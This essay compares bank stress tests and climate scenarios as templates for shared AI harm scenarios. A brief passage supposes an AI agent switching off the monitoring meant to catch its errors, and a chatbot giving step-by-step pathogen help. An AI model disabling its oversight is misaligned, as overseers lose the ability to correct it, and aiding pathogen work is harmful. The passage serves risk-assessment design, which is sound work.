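# Common stress scenarios in banking and climate policy as models for shared AI harm scenarios

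## What a common scenario is and who issues them

A common scenario is a description of a possible future that many institutions use in their own analysis, either because they must or by custom. Bank supervisors write them to test whether banks could absorb the losses of a deep recession and keep lending. Climate researchers and central banks write them so that separate studies of warming, harvests, disease or loan losses use the same assumptions and readers can compare the results. The Bank of England has run stress tests of this kind for British banks since 2014. It calls them concurrent because they apply "a common adverse scenario" to many banks' balance sheets at the same time.

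A common scenario usually has two parts. The first is a story, such as a worldwide recession that brings down property prices. The second is a set of projected values for variables such as unemployment, house prices or interest rates over the next few years. The story is meant to keep the numbers consistent with one another, and an institution can put the numbers into a model.

Readers easily mistake scenarios for forecasts, so issuers warn against it. When the Federal Reserve (2026), the central bank of the United States, issued its latest recession scenario, it warned that its scenarios "are not forecasts and should not be interpreted as predictions". The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) describes a "tail risk" that the Bank neither expects nor thinks likely. Unlike a forecast, a recession scenario can succeed even if the recession never comes, by exposing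 a weakness that the bank then repairs.

Supervisors usually aim for a common scenario that is "severe but plausible", not for the worst possible case. The plausibility requirement limits the severity, because an author could otherwise always add one more bank failure or one more war. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 scenario, US output fell by 7.8 percent from peak to trough and share prices fell by 50 percent. In its 2026 scenario, output fell by only 4.6 percent, but share prices fell by 58 percent. Each scenario was milder than the other on one measure, so neither was the worst possible.

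The third related idea is the threat model, a term from computer security. A threat model sets out who or what could do harm, by what means, and against which target. It covers a range of related events, whereas a scenario follows one course of events and specifies sizes and dates. Bank supervisors can work with a limited account of causes, since loan losses depend more on how many borrowers are out of work than on why. Security analysis, by contrast, deals mostly with the attacker's means and access.

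### From scenario to consequence: the 2026 US test

All the systems in banking and climate policy have the same five linked parts. The first is a written scenario. The second is a loss model, meaning the equations or judgements that turn a scenario into damage. The third is the institution's exposures, meaning what it has lent, what it owns and what it owes. The fourth is the result of applying the loss model to the scenario and the exposures, such as a sum of money or a fall in capital. The fifth is the consequence, which ranges from a binding legal requirement to just a published paper.

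In 2026, the Federal Reserve tested 32 banking groups against a scenario it calls "severely adverse". Its stress test rule covers groups with $100 billion or more in assets. The scenario is a global recession lasting into 2028, with particular stress in property and corporate debt. US unemployment rises by about 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10 percent. House prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices by 39 percent. The interest rate on three-month government debt drops to 0.1 percent, while companies with middling credit ratings have to pay much more than the government does to borrow. The Federal Reserve also tested ten banks with large trading or custody businesses against a sudden shock to market prices, the default of their largest trading partner, or both.

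The banks supply the second link, data on their finances and the riskiness of their holdings. The Federal Reserve supplies the third by running those data through models that it has developed or selected itself. Changes in exposures alone can alter the results considerably. Loan balances at the banks grew by around 10 percent during 2025, mostly in credit cards and in lending to businesses and other large borrowers, so the same recession would have caused larger losses than it would have a year earlier.

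The result was nearly $708 billion in losses across the 32 banks. According to the Federal Reserve, their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8 percent at the end of 2025 to a low of 11.2 percent, then recovered to 12.7 percent by early 2028. The capital ratio is a bank's common equity tier 1, meaning its own funds that can absorb losses, divided by its assets, with risky assets counted more heavily than safe ones. The legal minimum is 4.5 percent.

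The $708 billion of losses takes only 1.6 points off the ratio because the models count the income that banks keep earning during the hypothetical recession. Strong interest income in 2025 led the models to project stronger income under stress as well. The result therefore depends on both the severity of the scenario and the assumptions about income. The fall was smaller than in other recent years, though the comparison with 2025 is inexact because only 22 banks took part that year.

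In an ordinary year, the test results would help set each large bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2025) explains in the speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that the buffer equals the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5 percent. A bank whose ratio fell by 3 points and whose dividends came to half a point would have to hold 3.5 points above its minimum. The combined fall of 1.6 points is below the floor, which suggests that for a fair number of banks the floor would set the buffer and the test would not change it.

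In February 2026, however, the Federal Reserve's Board voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first correct its models in light of public comment. The 2026 test still ran, but its results did not change the buffers. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Board has since changed the rules for later years. It will take comments on scenarios and models annually and average the results over two years.

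### The exercise of 2009

Supervisors in the United States first used a stress test of this kind during a crisis. By the autumn of 2008, investors could not tell which large banks had mortgage losses big enough to make them fail, and many of the banks could not give a credible answer. Investors assumed the worst and sold, which made it even harder for the banks to raise money. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve responded in 2009 with the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, which tested the 19 institutions they considered most important to the financial system.

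The scenario was a recession deeper and longer than forecasters expected, with a further severe fall in house prices, because housing was the main concern. Regulators estimated what share of each category of loan would go bad in such a recession, and repeatedly discussed with the banks what each one held. They then published the scenario, the basic method and the results for each named firm. Ten of the 19 firms had to raise a total of $75 billion in capital within six months. Nine of the ten raised the money from private investors.

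Barr, who was at the Treasury at the time, calls the exercise remarkably successful, and bank shares did recover after the results came out in May. But he was close to the work, and his own account gives the scenario only part of the credit. Congress had already set aside public money that could fill any gap, the government was guaranteeing bank funding, and the Federal Reserve was supporting the wider economy. This backing mattered because hearing that a bank is several billion dollars short reassures investors only if they believe someone will cover the shortfall.

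The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made the emergency stress test annual. Instead of simply worsening the consensus forecast, the Federal Reserve began to design scenarios around themes. It also moved most of the loss calculation into its own models. The stress capital buffer tied the results directly to capital requirements only in 2020. Barr now wants to undo that link, arguing that supervisors would learn more from a test that did not set capital.

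### The European and British tests

The EU-wide stress test, coordinated by the European Banking Authority (EBA), divides the same work among more institutions. The 2025 round covered 64 banks from 17 countries, which together held three quarters of the EU banking sector's assets (EBA, 2025). The European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, design the adverse scenario. National central banks supply a baseline for comparison, and the EBA writes the method. Each bank must then calculate its own losses with its own models, within the limits of that method and under its supervisor's oversight, although the 2025 method no longer let banks project their own interest income. The banks lost €547 billion in the scenario, and their combined capital ratio fell by 3.7 percentage points to 12 percent.

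The EU-wide stress test has no pass mark, so no bank formally failed in 2025. The EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test results* show that every bank stayed above its core capital requirement and that one breached a separate limit on borrowing. Supervisors use the results in their yearly review of each bank. In the euro area, the largest fall in a bank's capital ratio determines its "Pillar 2 guidance", the additional capital the supervisor expects that bank to hold, according to the Cyprus Mail's *ECB finds euro area banks resilient under adverse stress test scenario* (2025).

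The Bank of England now runs its main stress test every other year. It writes the scenario and chooses the participants, which in 2025 were seven banking groups that account for 75 percent of lending to the British economy. The banks and the Bank of England each estimate the losses, and the final figures draw on both sets of estimates. The 2025 scenario begins with a shock to world supply. Gas prices rise by 300 percent, world trade shrinks by a fifth and British unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. The Bank of England's interest rate rises to 8 percent, whereas short-term rates fall almost to zero in the American scenario of 2026. Both scenarios are severe recessions, but a bank that withstands one could still do badly in the other.

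In the British test, the seven groups' combined capital ratio fell from 14.5 to 11.0 percent, and the Bank told none of them to strengthen its capital, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025). Supervisors use the result to help set each bank's buffer, but the Bank describes the link as not mechanical because they also consider how well the bank manages its risks and use their judgement. The British test is therefore somewhere between the American formula and an exercise run purely for information.

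### Climate scenarios

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) is a group of central banks and supervisors, with 141 members in May 2024. Its members write climate scenarios with researchers from five institutes, including the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. In November 2024 it published a set of seven scenarios, in which the world is between 1.1 °C and 3.0 °C warmer at the end of the century than in pre-industrial times (NGFS, 2024). The scenarios differ in their levels of physical risk and transition risk. Physical risk is the damage from a changed climate. Transition risk is the economic cost of moving away from fossil fuels, which is higher when governments act late or without coordination. In the Delayed Transition scenario, for example, governments add no climate policies until 2030 and then have to impose strong ones, while in Current Policies they never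 add any.

The NGFS describes its scenarios as plausible futures, "neither the most probable nor the most desirable". It also says that they cover both what can happen and what should happen. Net Zero 2050, for example, serves partly as a guide to policy. Bank stress tests cover only what can happen, such as a recession with 10 percent unemployment.

Anyone can download the scenarios for free, and they already include several of the steps needed to estimate a bank's losses. Three large models of energy, land use and emissions produce the pathways. A damage function, the loss model used in climate economics, converts temperature into lost output, and a macroeconomic model estimates the effects on the wider economy and financial markets. Each bank still has to work out which of its borrowers would default.

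The NGFS has no authority over banks. Its scenarios are binding only where a supervisor adopts them for its own exercise, and that supervisor decides how much depends on the results, which may be very little. The Bank of England, which ran a climate exercise for banks in 2021, classes such exercises as exploratory. It expects to publish only aggregate results from exploratory exercises and to use them for its general assessment of risk, while the recession test informs capital buffers.

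The pathways that climate scientists use are further removed from any supervisor. The best-known body associated with them is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research for governments and does not supervise or test institutions. The IPCC produced emissions scenarios in its early years, but *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter on their history, describes how the panel handed that work to the research community in 2006 and kept only a facilitating role. In practice, the separation is incomplete. Two of the three founders of the consortium that took over the coordination had helped write the panel's previous scenarios, and most leaders of the modelling groups have also written for the IPCC.

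The researchers built two sets of pathways. The Representative Concentration Pathways, or RCPs, describe how greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere, and each is named for the extra heating this causes, in watts per square metre. The original four were 2.6, 4.5, 6 and 8.5. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, or SSPs, are five stories about population, economic growth and technology in a world without climate policy. Because the two sets were separate, climate modellers could start work on the RCPs before social scientists finished the SSPs. Combined, they form a grid of five stories by seven levels of heating, though some combinations have no model run.

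Researchers choose the combinations they need from the grid. *Projecting long-term excess risks of major infectious diseases*, a study of extreme weather and illness in Thailand, uses four of them. *Ozone pollution reduction partially offsets the negative impact of climate change mitigation*, a study of world hunger, pairs the middle-of-the-road story with one low and one high level of heating. Its models all take population and economic output from the shared database, but each handles diets, land use and trade differently. Researchers use the shared scenarios mostly out of custom, because a study with its own assumptions is hard to compare with the others, and no rule requires them to. No institution's capital or licence depends on the results, although the findings may reach governments through the IPCC's reports.

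### Which layers are common

"Common" therefore means something different in each system. All five have a shared story and shared main variables, but less is shared in the later steps.

| System | Who must use it | Loss model | Pass mark | What depends on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US test | Large banks, by law | The supervisor's own, the same for all | Legal minimum ratios | The stress capital buffer |
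| EU-wide test | Banks in the sample | Each bank's own, within a common method | None | Supervisors' guidance on extra capital |
| Bank of England test | Banks that the Bank selects | The banks' and the Bank's estimates together | Each bank's own minimum, with judgement | One input to capital buffers |
| NGFS scenarios | Nobody, unless a supervisor adopts them | Shared as far as the economy; the user's own for loan losses | None | Whatever the adopting supervisor decides |
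| RCPs and SSPs | Nobody; researchers do by custom | Each study's own | None | Nothing directly |

The loss model column probably matters most for comparing results. Two American banks with identical loans should show the same losses, because the test applies the same set of models to both. Two European banks with identical loans might report different losses, so when results differ, a supervisor has to find out whether the gap reflects better lending or more lenient modelling. The EBA notes that banks still need to improve how they model the effects on different industries. The drawback of the American approach is that a mistake in the shared model affects every bank's result.

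### AI harm scenarios

An AI harm scenario describes a course of events in which an AI system causes or enables serious damage. A developer or a government uses it to decide what to test and what safeguards to require. One scenario might describe a person with little scientific training who gets step-by-step help from a chatbot in making a dangerous pathogen. Another might describe an AI agent with access to a company's computers that switches off the monitoring meant to catch its errors. The chain from banking applies at least in outline. The exposures are what the system can do, who can access it and what defences are in place, and the consequence is a decision to release, restrict or withhold the system.

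The case for shared scenarios is that outsiders cannot see a firm's risks and have to rely on what it chooses to report, much as investors did in 2008. Two developers might each announce that their systems pose little danger of aiding a cyberattack, but if one considered an amateur working for an afternoon and the other a trained team working for months, nobody outside can tell which system is safer. A developer that writes its own scenario may also choose, even in good faith, one that its safeguards already handle. If both developers had to use the same scenario, a government could compare their answers.

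## How severity is set in bank stress tests

Severity is the size of the shock in a scenario, and judging that size requires a benchmark. Unemployment of 10 percent would be severe for a country used to 3 percent but an improvement for one that has 14 percent. In the European Central Bank (ECB) study *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios*, Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues (2025) name three benchmarks: past crises, the economy's starting point and the range of possible future outcomes.

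The 2026 US scenario can look too harsh or too mild, depending on how severity is measured. In the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), unemployment rises from 4.5 percent at the end of 2025 to 10 percent in the third quarter of 2027. That peak matches the Federal Reserve's average for severe recessions. The 5.5-point increase, however, is larger than the 3 to 5 points seen in severe US recessions of the past half-century, excluding the pandemic. The peak is also about 5.5 points above the expected path, since forecasters thought unemployment would stay between 4.2 and 4.6 percent.

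### The guides for unemployment and house prices

The Federal Reserve bases its severely adverse scenario on what it calls the recession approach, in which the economy behaves roughly as it did in American recessions since the Second World War. It also considered a probabilistic approach, in which staff would forecast the economy with a large model and then pick an outcome severe enough that its estimated probability is only, for example, 5 percent or 1 percent.

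The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a rule proposal, explains why the Federal Reserve chose the recession approach. This approach guarantees a downturn of a chosen depth, whereas an outcome set at 5 percent probability during a boom might be little worse than a weak year. That probability would also depend on the model used to estimate it. The Federal Reserve also thinks people find it easier to picture an economy in recession than a distance from a forecast. The drawback is that the scenario has no stated likelihood, so readers can compare its depth with earlier recessions but can't tell whether to expect one like it every twenty years or every two hundred.

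The Federal Reserve sets unemployment first, because it considers unemployment the best single summary of bad economic conditions, and then makes the other variables broadly consistent with it. Since before the recent reforms it has had a written rule for this, which it calls a guide. Unemployment rises by 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters. If that would leave it below 10 percent, it goes to 10 percent instead, at least in most cases. The peak is therefore the larger of two numbers:

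peak = max(start + rise, 10 percent), with a rise of 3 to 5 points

If unemployment starts at 4.5 percent, as in the 2026 test, even the largest rise in the range, 5 points, would bring it only to 9.5 percent. The 10 percent floor therefore sets the peak, and unemployment rises by 5.5 points. If unemployment starts at 8 percent, a rise of 3 to 5 points brings it to between 11 and 13 percent, so the floor has no effect. Unemployment peaks higher in the second case, but the increase is smaller. The floor always sets the peak when unemployment starts below 5 percent, and never does when it starts above 7 percent.

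The guide produces a bigger rise in good times because banks behave differently in booms and slumps. During a long boom few borrowers default, so banks come to expect low losses and take more risk. Supervisors find that risk hard to spot while almost everyone is still repaying their loans. Late in a slump, many of the weakest loans have already failed and banks have often cut back their lending, sometimes even to people who could repay. If a supervisor then demanded much more capital, banks might cut lending further and deepen the slump. Economists call a rule with this effect procyclical because it amplifies the economy's swings.

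Simpler rules handle this badly. If unemployment always rose by 4 points, it would peak at 8.5 percent in the first economy and 12 percent in the second, so tests would be easier in booms than in slumps. If it always rose to 10 percent, the test would include no rise in a country where unemployment was already 10 percent. The Federal Reserve also considered a rise of 4 points or to 10 percent, whichever is higher, but rejected it because it wanted to be able to choose a smaller rise when unemployment is already high. If unemployment starts at 8 percent, the Federal Reserve can choose a 3-point rise to 11 percent, the level the United States reached in late 1982.

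The Federal Reserve says a typical rise is about 4 points, with larger rises when risks are building up and smaller ones early in a recovery. Applying the guide therefore still requires some judgement. The Federal Reserve says it aims to avoid making the swings worse, not to cancel them out.

Scenarios set in good and bad times differ less in severity on the third yardstick, the expected path. Early in a recovery, forecasters usually expect unemployment to fall. If they expect a drop from 8 to 6.5 percent, a scenario that peaks at 11 percent is 4.5 points worse than the forecast, although unemployment rises only 3 points from the start. Late in a boom, forecasters often expect unemployment to drift up. If they expect a rise from 4.5 to 5 percent, a scenario that peaks at 10 percent is 5 points worse than the forecast and 5.5 points above the start. The boom scenario is therefore nearly twice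 as harsh as the recovery scenario when measured from the start, but the two are almost equal when measured from the forecast.

A faster rise in unemployment also makes a scenario more severe, because banks have less time to adapt. The 2025 proposal therefore specifies a curve that is steep at first and flattens towards the peak. If the peak comes after T quarters, the share of the rise completed after t quarters is 1 − (1 − t/T)². For a rise of 5.5 points over seven quarters, unemployment goes from 4.5 percent to about 6 percent in the first quarter and 7.2 percent in the second, so nearly half the rise comes in the first six months.

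The other long-standing guide covers house prices. These tend to rise over the decades, so the Federal Reserve uses the ratio of house prices to disposable income per person. In the scenario, this ratio falls by at least 25 percent, or to the low it reached in early 2012 after the financial crisis, whichever is the larger fall. If that low is set at 100, a ratio starting at 120 would have to fall only 17 percent to reach it, so the 25 percent minimum applies and the ratio drops to 90. A ratio starting at 150 falls by a third, to 100. Above about 133, a higher starting ratio means a larger percentage fall, so this guide also makes the test harsher when house prices are high relative to income.

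The 25 percent figure is the average fall in the three national housing slumps since 1980. The fall in the worst slump, after 2006, was more than 40 percent, but the Federal Reserve thought it unreasonable to assume a fall that large in a market where houses were already cheap.

Stress tests need a separate guide for house prices because these do not reliably fall in national recessions. A scenario copied from an average recession would probably understate the danger to mortgage lenders. Regional housing slumps brought on regional banking crises in Texas in the 1980s and in New England and California in the early 1990s, and in each case house prices fell steeply relative to incomes.

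The scenario cannot follow the timing of past slumps closely, because the ratio took between 19 and 30 quarters to reach its low in the three national slumps and the stress test covers only nine quarters of results. The Federal Reserve therefore looked for the worst stretches within those slumps and placed the low between the eighth and tenth quarters of the scenario. This makes the fall much faster than in a full housing slump, but no faster than in the worst part of the last one, when the ratio fell by 24 percent in the six quarters to the end of 2008.

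### Guides for the rest of the scenario

The Federal Reserve used to set most other variables using models, history and its own judgement, without publishing ranges. In 2025 it proposed to keep the two existing guides and add new ones for share prices, commercial property, market volatility, several interest rates and conditions abroad. The Board adopted the reforms by six votes to one in September 2026, Campbell reported. The final rules largely match the proposal, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Federal Reserve had already made its 2026 scenario consistent with the proposed guides.

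| Variable | Guide as proposed in 2025 | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Up 3 to 5 points, or to 10 percent if that is higher | Up 5.5 points, to 10 percent |
| House prices relative to income | Down 25 percent, or to the low of early 2012 if that is a larger fall | House prices themselves down 30 percent |
| Share prices | Down 40 to 60 percent, depending on the past year | Down 58 percent |
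| Commercial property prices | Down 30 to 45 percent | Down 39 percent |
| Extra interest that companies with middling credit ratings pay, compared with the government | To between 5 and 6 points, or up by about 1 point if that is higher | To 5.7 points |
| Extra interest on mortgages, on the same basis | Up 0.7 to 1.6 points, and to at least 2.8 points | Up 1.3 points, to 3.4 points |
| VIX, an index of share price volatility | To between 65 and 75, or up by 10 if that is higher | To 72 |

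Each range runs from the least stress the Federal Reserve would consider credible to the most it considers plausible. The Federal Reserve can go outside a range to test a particular danger, such as an overheated market, but it has to explain why and invite comments.

The guide for share prices leaves the least to judgement. Prices fall by 50 percent plus half of whatever they gained over the previous year, up to a maximum of 60 percent. If prices dropped over that year, the fall is smaller, with a minimum of 40 percent. The final 2026 scenario, published in February, has a fall of 58 percent, which corresponds to a gain of about 16 percent in the year before. The draft that the Federal Reserve published for comment in October 2025 had a fall of 54 percent. A market that has risen fast may have further to fall, which is a reason to make the test harder after a good year, though a bank with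 a large share portfolio might find that unfair.

One commenter objected that the guide allows a larger fall in share prices than any on record. According to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026), share prices fell by 46 percent in both the 1973 and 2001 recessions and by 48 percent in the crisis of 2007–2009. The Federal Reserve replied that a test has to look forward and may go beyond past events. Its 2025 proposal gives a better reason, that one scenario has to stand in for many. A bank that can survive a recession somewhat worse than any on record can probably also survive other events that would cost it about as much. This reasoning fails for events that would cost the bank more, and a recession with falling interest rates is a poor guide to its losses from rising ones.

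### Whether the shocks could happen together

A scenario can be implausible even when each number in it is plausible. The commenter who called the 2026 scenario too severe also complained that its variables would interact implausibly. The Federal Reserve accepted that the mix might not resemble any past recession, but pointed out that past recessions have not resembled each other either. It uses a small economic model to keep output, income and inflation consistent with unemployment. It also reduced some of the sudden price shocks applied to banks with large trading businesses, and Federal Reserve staff cited the shocks' "joint plausibility" as one reason in a memo.

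Statisticians have a standard way to measure this, called the Mahalanobis distance. It expresses how far a combination of values lies from normal, taking into account which variables usually move together. For two variables it is simple to calculate. Let u be the change in unemployment and h the change in house prices, each measured in standard deviations, so that a value of 1 is a fairly ordinary movement and 3 is a rare one. Let ρ be the correlation between them, which runs from −1 (they always move in opposite directions) to 1 (they always move together). The distance D is given by:

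D² = (u² − 2ρuh + h²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the correlation is −0.6, so house prices tend to fall when unemployment rises. In the first scenario, unemployment is up by 3 and house prices are down by 2. The numerator is 9 − 7.2 + 4 = 5.8. Dividing by 0.64 gives 9.06, and the square root gives a distance of about 3.0. In the second scenario, unemployment is also up by 3, but house prices are up by 2. The numerator becomes 9 + 7.2 + 4 = 20.2, and the distance is about 5.6.

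Individually, the shocks are equally large in both scenarios. But if the variables followed a normal distribution, about 1 outcome in 90 would be at least as extreme as the first scenario, and about 1 in 7 million would be at least as extreme as the second. Real economies have extreme years much more often than a normal distribution implies, so these odds are useful mainly for comparing the two scenarios.

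Leaving a variable unchanged can also make a scenario less plausible. If unemployment rises by 3 and house prices do not change, the distance is 3.75, which is further from normal than if house prices fall by 2. With a correlation of −0.6, the most plausible change in house prices is a fall of 1.8. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer et al., 2009) proves more generally that when a supervisor stresses only some of the variables, the scenario is most plausible if the others take their expected values given the stressed ones.

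Their main proposal was to replace hand-picked scenarios with the "maximum loss" method. The supervisor chooses a distance, such as 3, and searches every combination of shocks within it for the one that costs the bank most. This treats the two parts of "severe but plausible" separately, with the distance setting the limit of plausibility and the search finding the most severe scenario within it. A bank that passes then knows that no other scenario within the limit would have been worse, which it couldn't learn from a scenario that someone chose because it looked bad.

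The search produces different results for different banks. Suppose a credit card lender loses $2 billion for each standard deviation that unemployment rises and $1 billion for each that house prices fall, while a mortgage lender loses $1 billion and $3 billion respectively. In the scenario where unemployment rises by 3 standard deviations and house prices fall by 2, the card lender loses $8 billion and the mortgage lender loses $9 billion.

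Among scenarios as far from normal as the common one, the worst for the card lender is a rise of 2.9 and a fall of 2.4, which costs it $8.2 billion. The worst for the mortgage lender is a rise of 2.3 and a fall of 2.9, which costs it about $11 billion. The common scenario produces a loss close to the card lender's worst case but understates the mortgage lender's by nearly a fifth.

A single scenario for all banks can miss the weak points of individual banks. The Federal Reserve considered writing market shocks tailored to each trading bank, but decided against it because the results would no longer be comparable. The 2026 rules move slightly toward tailoring. 鲍 reports that banks with large trading businesses will face two sets of market shocks each year, and that the Federal Reserve will count whichever produces the larger loss.

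The distance is also only as accurate as the correlation used to calculate it. With a correlation of zero, both scenarios above would lie at 3.6, and a supervisor would have no reason to prefer one to the other. The Federal Reserve says that the historical link between national house prices and unemployment "is not strong", although local studies do find one, so −0.6 may well overstate it. Correlations can also change during a crisis, when investors sell many kinds of assets at once, so a supervisor who relied on figures from calm years could wrongly dismiss a combination as implausible.

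### Scoring the European scenarios

Figueres and colleagues scored the scenarios of successive EU-wide tests to find out whether they had become harsher. Their simplest measure compares a scenario with past crises. For each variable, the average of the mild episodes scores 0 and the worst episode scores 100. If unemployment averaged 9 percent in the mild episodes and reached 12 percent in the worst, a scenario with 11 percent would score 67. They score both the most extreme value in the scenario and its largest gap from the forecast, then average the scores across variables. One version gives more weight to variables that reduced bank capital more in earlier tests. On these scores, the 2023 and 2025 scenarios are the harshest.

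Their second measure assesses the variables in combination. They use a statistical model to estimate how the variables usually move together and what random shocks normally hit them, then calculate how far those shocks would have to shift to turn the forecast into the adverse scenario. This is similar to the Mahalanobis distance, but they express the result as the bias of a coin. A score of 0.5 is a fair coin and means that the scenario needs no unusual shocks. A score near 1 is a coin that almost always lands on the same side and means that the scenario needs very unusual shocks.

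The 2020 scenario scored 0.81 and the 2021 scenario slightly more. The score rose to about 0.93 in 2023 and fell to about 0.90 in 2025. An earlier study had described a scenario with a score of 0.83 as unlikely but not completely implausible, and the paper that reports the 2020 to 2025 scores treats 0.8 as a sensible minimum for a severe scenario. It suggests no maximum, which is a weakness. A higher score means that a scenario is both more severe and less plausible, so a supervisor cannot tell from the score alone when a scenario is too extreme.

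A third measure accounts for how fragile the financial system was at the start, and it narrowly reverses the severity ranking of the last two tests, 2023 and 2025. It compares each scenario's path for economic output with the worst 5, 10 and 20 percent of estimated outcomes, given the financial stress in that scenario. The 2025 recession is more extreme for the conditions of the time because the scenario began in a calmer period, whereas the 2023 scenario began when financial stress was already high, which made a deep recession less surprising.

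The comparison with past crises and the coin score both show the European scenarios growing harsher up to 2023. The measure based on financial stress covers only the 2023 and 2025 tests, so it cannot confirm that trend. After 2023, severity changed little, and the measures differ on whether it rose or fell. The ECB helped design the scenarios it is grading, but it has published its method, and one of its measures shows a slight easing in 2025.

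### Whether the American test is getting milder

In the United States, the debate is about whether the stress test has become less severe. Barr, who cast the only vote against the 2026 reforms, has warned for some time that the test is getting weaker. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, called the scenario then proposed for 2026 "at the low end of stressfulness compared to prior tests". The June 2026 results seemed to support his view. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform.

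A small fall in capital can have causes other than a mild scenario. If a bank's capital ratio falls by 3 points in one test and 2 points in the next, the recession may have been shallower, the loss models may have become more lenient, or the bank may have become stronger. Figueres and colleagues distinguish severity from capital losses for this reason, and add that some shocks hurt the economy while helping banks. Rising interest rates, for instance, can increase what banks earn on their loans. To find out which explanation is right, a supervisor would have to change one thing at a time, for example by running the new balance sheets through the old scenario and models.

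The evidence on the scenario itself is mixed. Output falls by much less than in the 2025 scenario, but share prices fall by more. Unemployment rises by less than in some earlier years because the guide sets a floor of 10 percent for its peak. US unemployment was about 3.6 percent at the end of 2022, so reaching 10 percent took a rise of 6.4 points. By the end of 2025 it was 4.5 percent, and a rise of 5.5 points was enough. As long as the floor decides the peak, every increase in actual unemployment reduces the rise in the scenario by the same amount. Measured by the rise in unemployment, severity therefore fell without anyone deciding to lower it, while the peak did not change. Barr's description may be fair on jobs and output, but his statement includes no ranking or score to support it.

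In its review of comments, the Board responded to a commenter who found the scenario too harsh by calling its overall severity appropriate. It said that it had based the values on the upper third of the proposed ranges and then adjusted them for new data. The published figures roughly fit this, with corporate interest, mortgage interest and market volatility about two-thirds of the way up their ranges and commercial property slightly lower. This is evidence that the Board did not choose the mildest recession its guides allowed. Barr's criticism could still hold, because the ranges are new and a scenario near the top of them could be milder than those of earlier years.

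Barr's case on the loss models is stronger because he changed only the models and kept the scenarios and banks the same. He estimates that the new models for credit, market and operational losses would have left the banks' capital ratios about 1 percentage point higher in the 2024 or 2025 test, or roughly $115 billion. One of his examples is the model for operational losses, such as those from fraud and lawsuits. It no longer depends on the state of the economy, so a deeper recession would not increase the losses it projects. He wants the models to err on the side of caution because the test leaves out contagion, in which trouble at one large bank spreads to others.

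One point is large compared with the total fall of 1.6 points in the 2026 test, but it would be wrong to add the two together because the Board also changed its model of bank income, which it expected to offset most of the effect. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the new income model relies on the industry's own estimates and gives banks a reason to make those estimates optimistic. When the Board approved the final scenario, Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected to the models "apart from the scenarios themselves". 鲍 reports that the Board expects the reforms as a whole to have no material effect on overall capital requirements.

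The banks had also become stronger in at least one way, because their higher interest income would have reduced the fall in capital even with the same scenario and models. The evidence suggests that changes in the banks, the scenario and the models may all have contributed, though the scenario's role is probably the least clear. There is too little evidence to say how much each one mattered.

Barr's larger worry is that yearly comments will make the tests progressively easier, because he expects banks to object to whatever raises their capital requirements and stay silent about whatever lowers them. The first round supports this only slightly. The Board received five comments on the 2026 scenario. It kept the 10 percent peak in unemployment, and the falls in house and share prices both became slightly larger as new data came in. It refused to limit the extra interest on corporate debt to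 4.8 percentage points instead of 5.7, or to let market volatility fade faster after its peak, even though it accepted that a faster fade might fit the historical data well. The banks' gains came in the shocks for trading businesses, where the Board reduced the losses on some mortgage securities and commodities. A single round is a weak test of Barr's prediction, since he expects the pressure to build over several years.

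## Climate scenarios without probabilities and the dispute over RCP8.5

The Federal Reserve assigns no probability to the recession in its stress scenario, but anyone can compare it with past recessions. Climate researchers have no such record, because no industrial society has lived through three or four degrees of warming. Their scenarios also run to 2100, and the outcome depends heavily on what governments do after reading them. The researchers who write the shared pathways have declined to say how likely each one is. Many users then assigned their own likelihoods, and they made the worst mistakes with RCP8.5, the highest pathway.

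### How the pathways and stories fit together

The 8.5 in RCP8.5 is the radiative forcing, or extra heating, in 2100, in watts per square metre. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) point out in *Factcheck* that some readers mistake it for degrees of warming. The IPCC's 2013 report put the warming under RCP8.5 at 4.3 °C by the last two decades of the century, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4 °C.

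The five development stories, the SSPs, are sustainability (SSP1), the middle of the road (SSP2), regional rivalry (SSP3), inequality (SSP4) and growth built on fossil fuels (SSP5). *Depopulation and aging*, a study of Croatia, lists a world population in 2100 of about 7 billion in SSP1 and SSP5 and about 13 billion in SSP3. The stories also differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and to live with a changed climate. People in SSP5 are rich but depend on coal, oil and gas, while those in SSP3 are poor and their governments barely cooperate.

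To fill one cell of the grid, modellers start with a story's population and economic growth and run a large model of energy, land use and the economy without any climate policy. They then add climate policies to this baseline run until the forcing in 2100 falls to the level they want. *New land-use change scenarios for Brazil* describes this procedure, in which each story has one baseline and several versions with policy. SSP2-4.5, for instance, is the middle-of-the-road story with enough policy to hold the forcing to 4.5 watts. Climate models then calculate temperature and rainfall from the resulting gases.

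*Health in the New Scenarios for Climate Change Research* calls the grid a toolkit, in contrast to the ready-made packages of the previous generation. Climate models need so much computing that modelling groups can run only a few scenarios. The toolkit saves a great deal of computing because one climate run can be used with several stories about society, since the atmosphere responds to a tonne of carbon dioxide in the same way whichever society emitted it.

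Any story can in principle be paired with any level of forcing, but *Statistically downscaled CMIP6 ocean variables for European waters* notes that some pairs make more sense than others. The IPCC's sixth report relied mainly on five. Two of them combine SSP1 with very low forcing, at 1.9 and 2.6 watts per square metre. The other three are SSP2-4.5, SSP3-7.0 and SSP5-8.5, which succeeded RCP8.5 as the highest pathway. The grid does not assign relative likelihoods to the pairs.

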